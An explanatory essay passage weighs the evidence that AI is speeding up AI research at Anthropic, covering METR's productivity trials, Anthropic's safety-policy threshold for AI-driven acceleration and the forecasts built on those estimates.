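Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggested a higher share in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan gave no single figure, but if the share were 80%, algorithms would have to improve 2.25 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labor speed-up of about 5, near the low end of Cotra's range.

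Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a company can train a model fairly cheaply after spending heavily on experiments to learn how. They also support Tadepalli's point that experiments deserve some of the credit. If Anthropic increased its compute for experiments, Cotra's second step needs less extra labor, and the 10 falls further.

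### Controlled trials of productivity

Good AI has made it much harder to run controlled trials, the obvious way to test whether AI makes people two, five or ten times as productive. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by about 20%, used data from February to June 2025. The tools were far weaker then, so the trial provides little evidence about 2026.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trusted its data in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and did nothing for the other half, and the first half stayed away, the trial would show no gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour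 to $50, which changed who signed up. It is also hard to say how long any one task took when a developer runs several agents at once.

METR (2026) planned to try shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and to make more use of questionnaires and records of how people work. In one early attempt, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. It used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time the person spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. That is a wide range for seven people at one organisation, and the data cover only tasks for which they chose to use Claude Code.

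It also measures speed, which can be very different from value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, asking how much more value people created with AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, which is 16 times as fast. But if the researcher would never have spent two days on it, the chart may be worth only an hour or two of ordinary work. The 12-times figure in Anthropic's polls may include a good deal of work like this.

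The latest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, avoids both problems. All participants worked on the same task, so AI could not change what they chose to do, and all of them got an AI model, so nobody had a reason to stay away. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

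This is a large gain for two models released only four months apart, in February and June. The comparison is with an AI that was already useful, so the benefit of Fable 5 over no AI should be larger by whatever Opus 4.6 contributed. However, the result comes from a pilot, and the task suits AI well because the score is how fast the script runs. In the imaginary ten-day project, Fable 5 would speed up the three days of coding and perhaps some of the analysis. The trial supports the view that newer models speed up research engineering a lot, but it can't show whether Anthropic's researchers are 2 or 10 times as productive overall.

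### Anthropic's threshold and the forecasts

The size of the acceleration also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets a threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

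According to Anthropic's public risk report in August, AI's effect was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

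Anthropic said on 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public data are not precise enough to confirm this or rule it out, because METR's central figure of 1.9 is just short of 2 and its interval extends well to either side. The answer makes no difference under the policy, because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

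METR's estimate surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the analysis behind this finding as well.

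The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

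The forecast's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The timing suggests that this was METR's estimate for Anthropic. The forecast therefore depends on the same disputed numbers and is not independent evidence of acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 70% faster. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has made progress 20% faster. Either speedup would help the next model arrive sooner, but the larger one would compound much more quickly.

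The next year of model releases should help distinguish between these explanations. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's scores should rise faster and faster as its models take over more of the research. If the acceleration came mainly from Anthropic adopting reasoning training later than OpenAI, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024.
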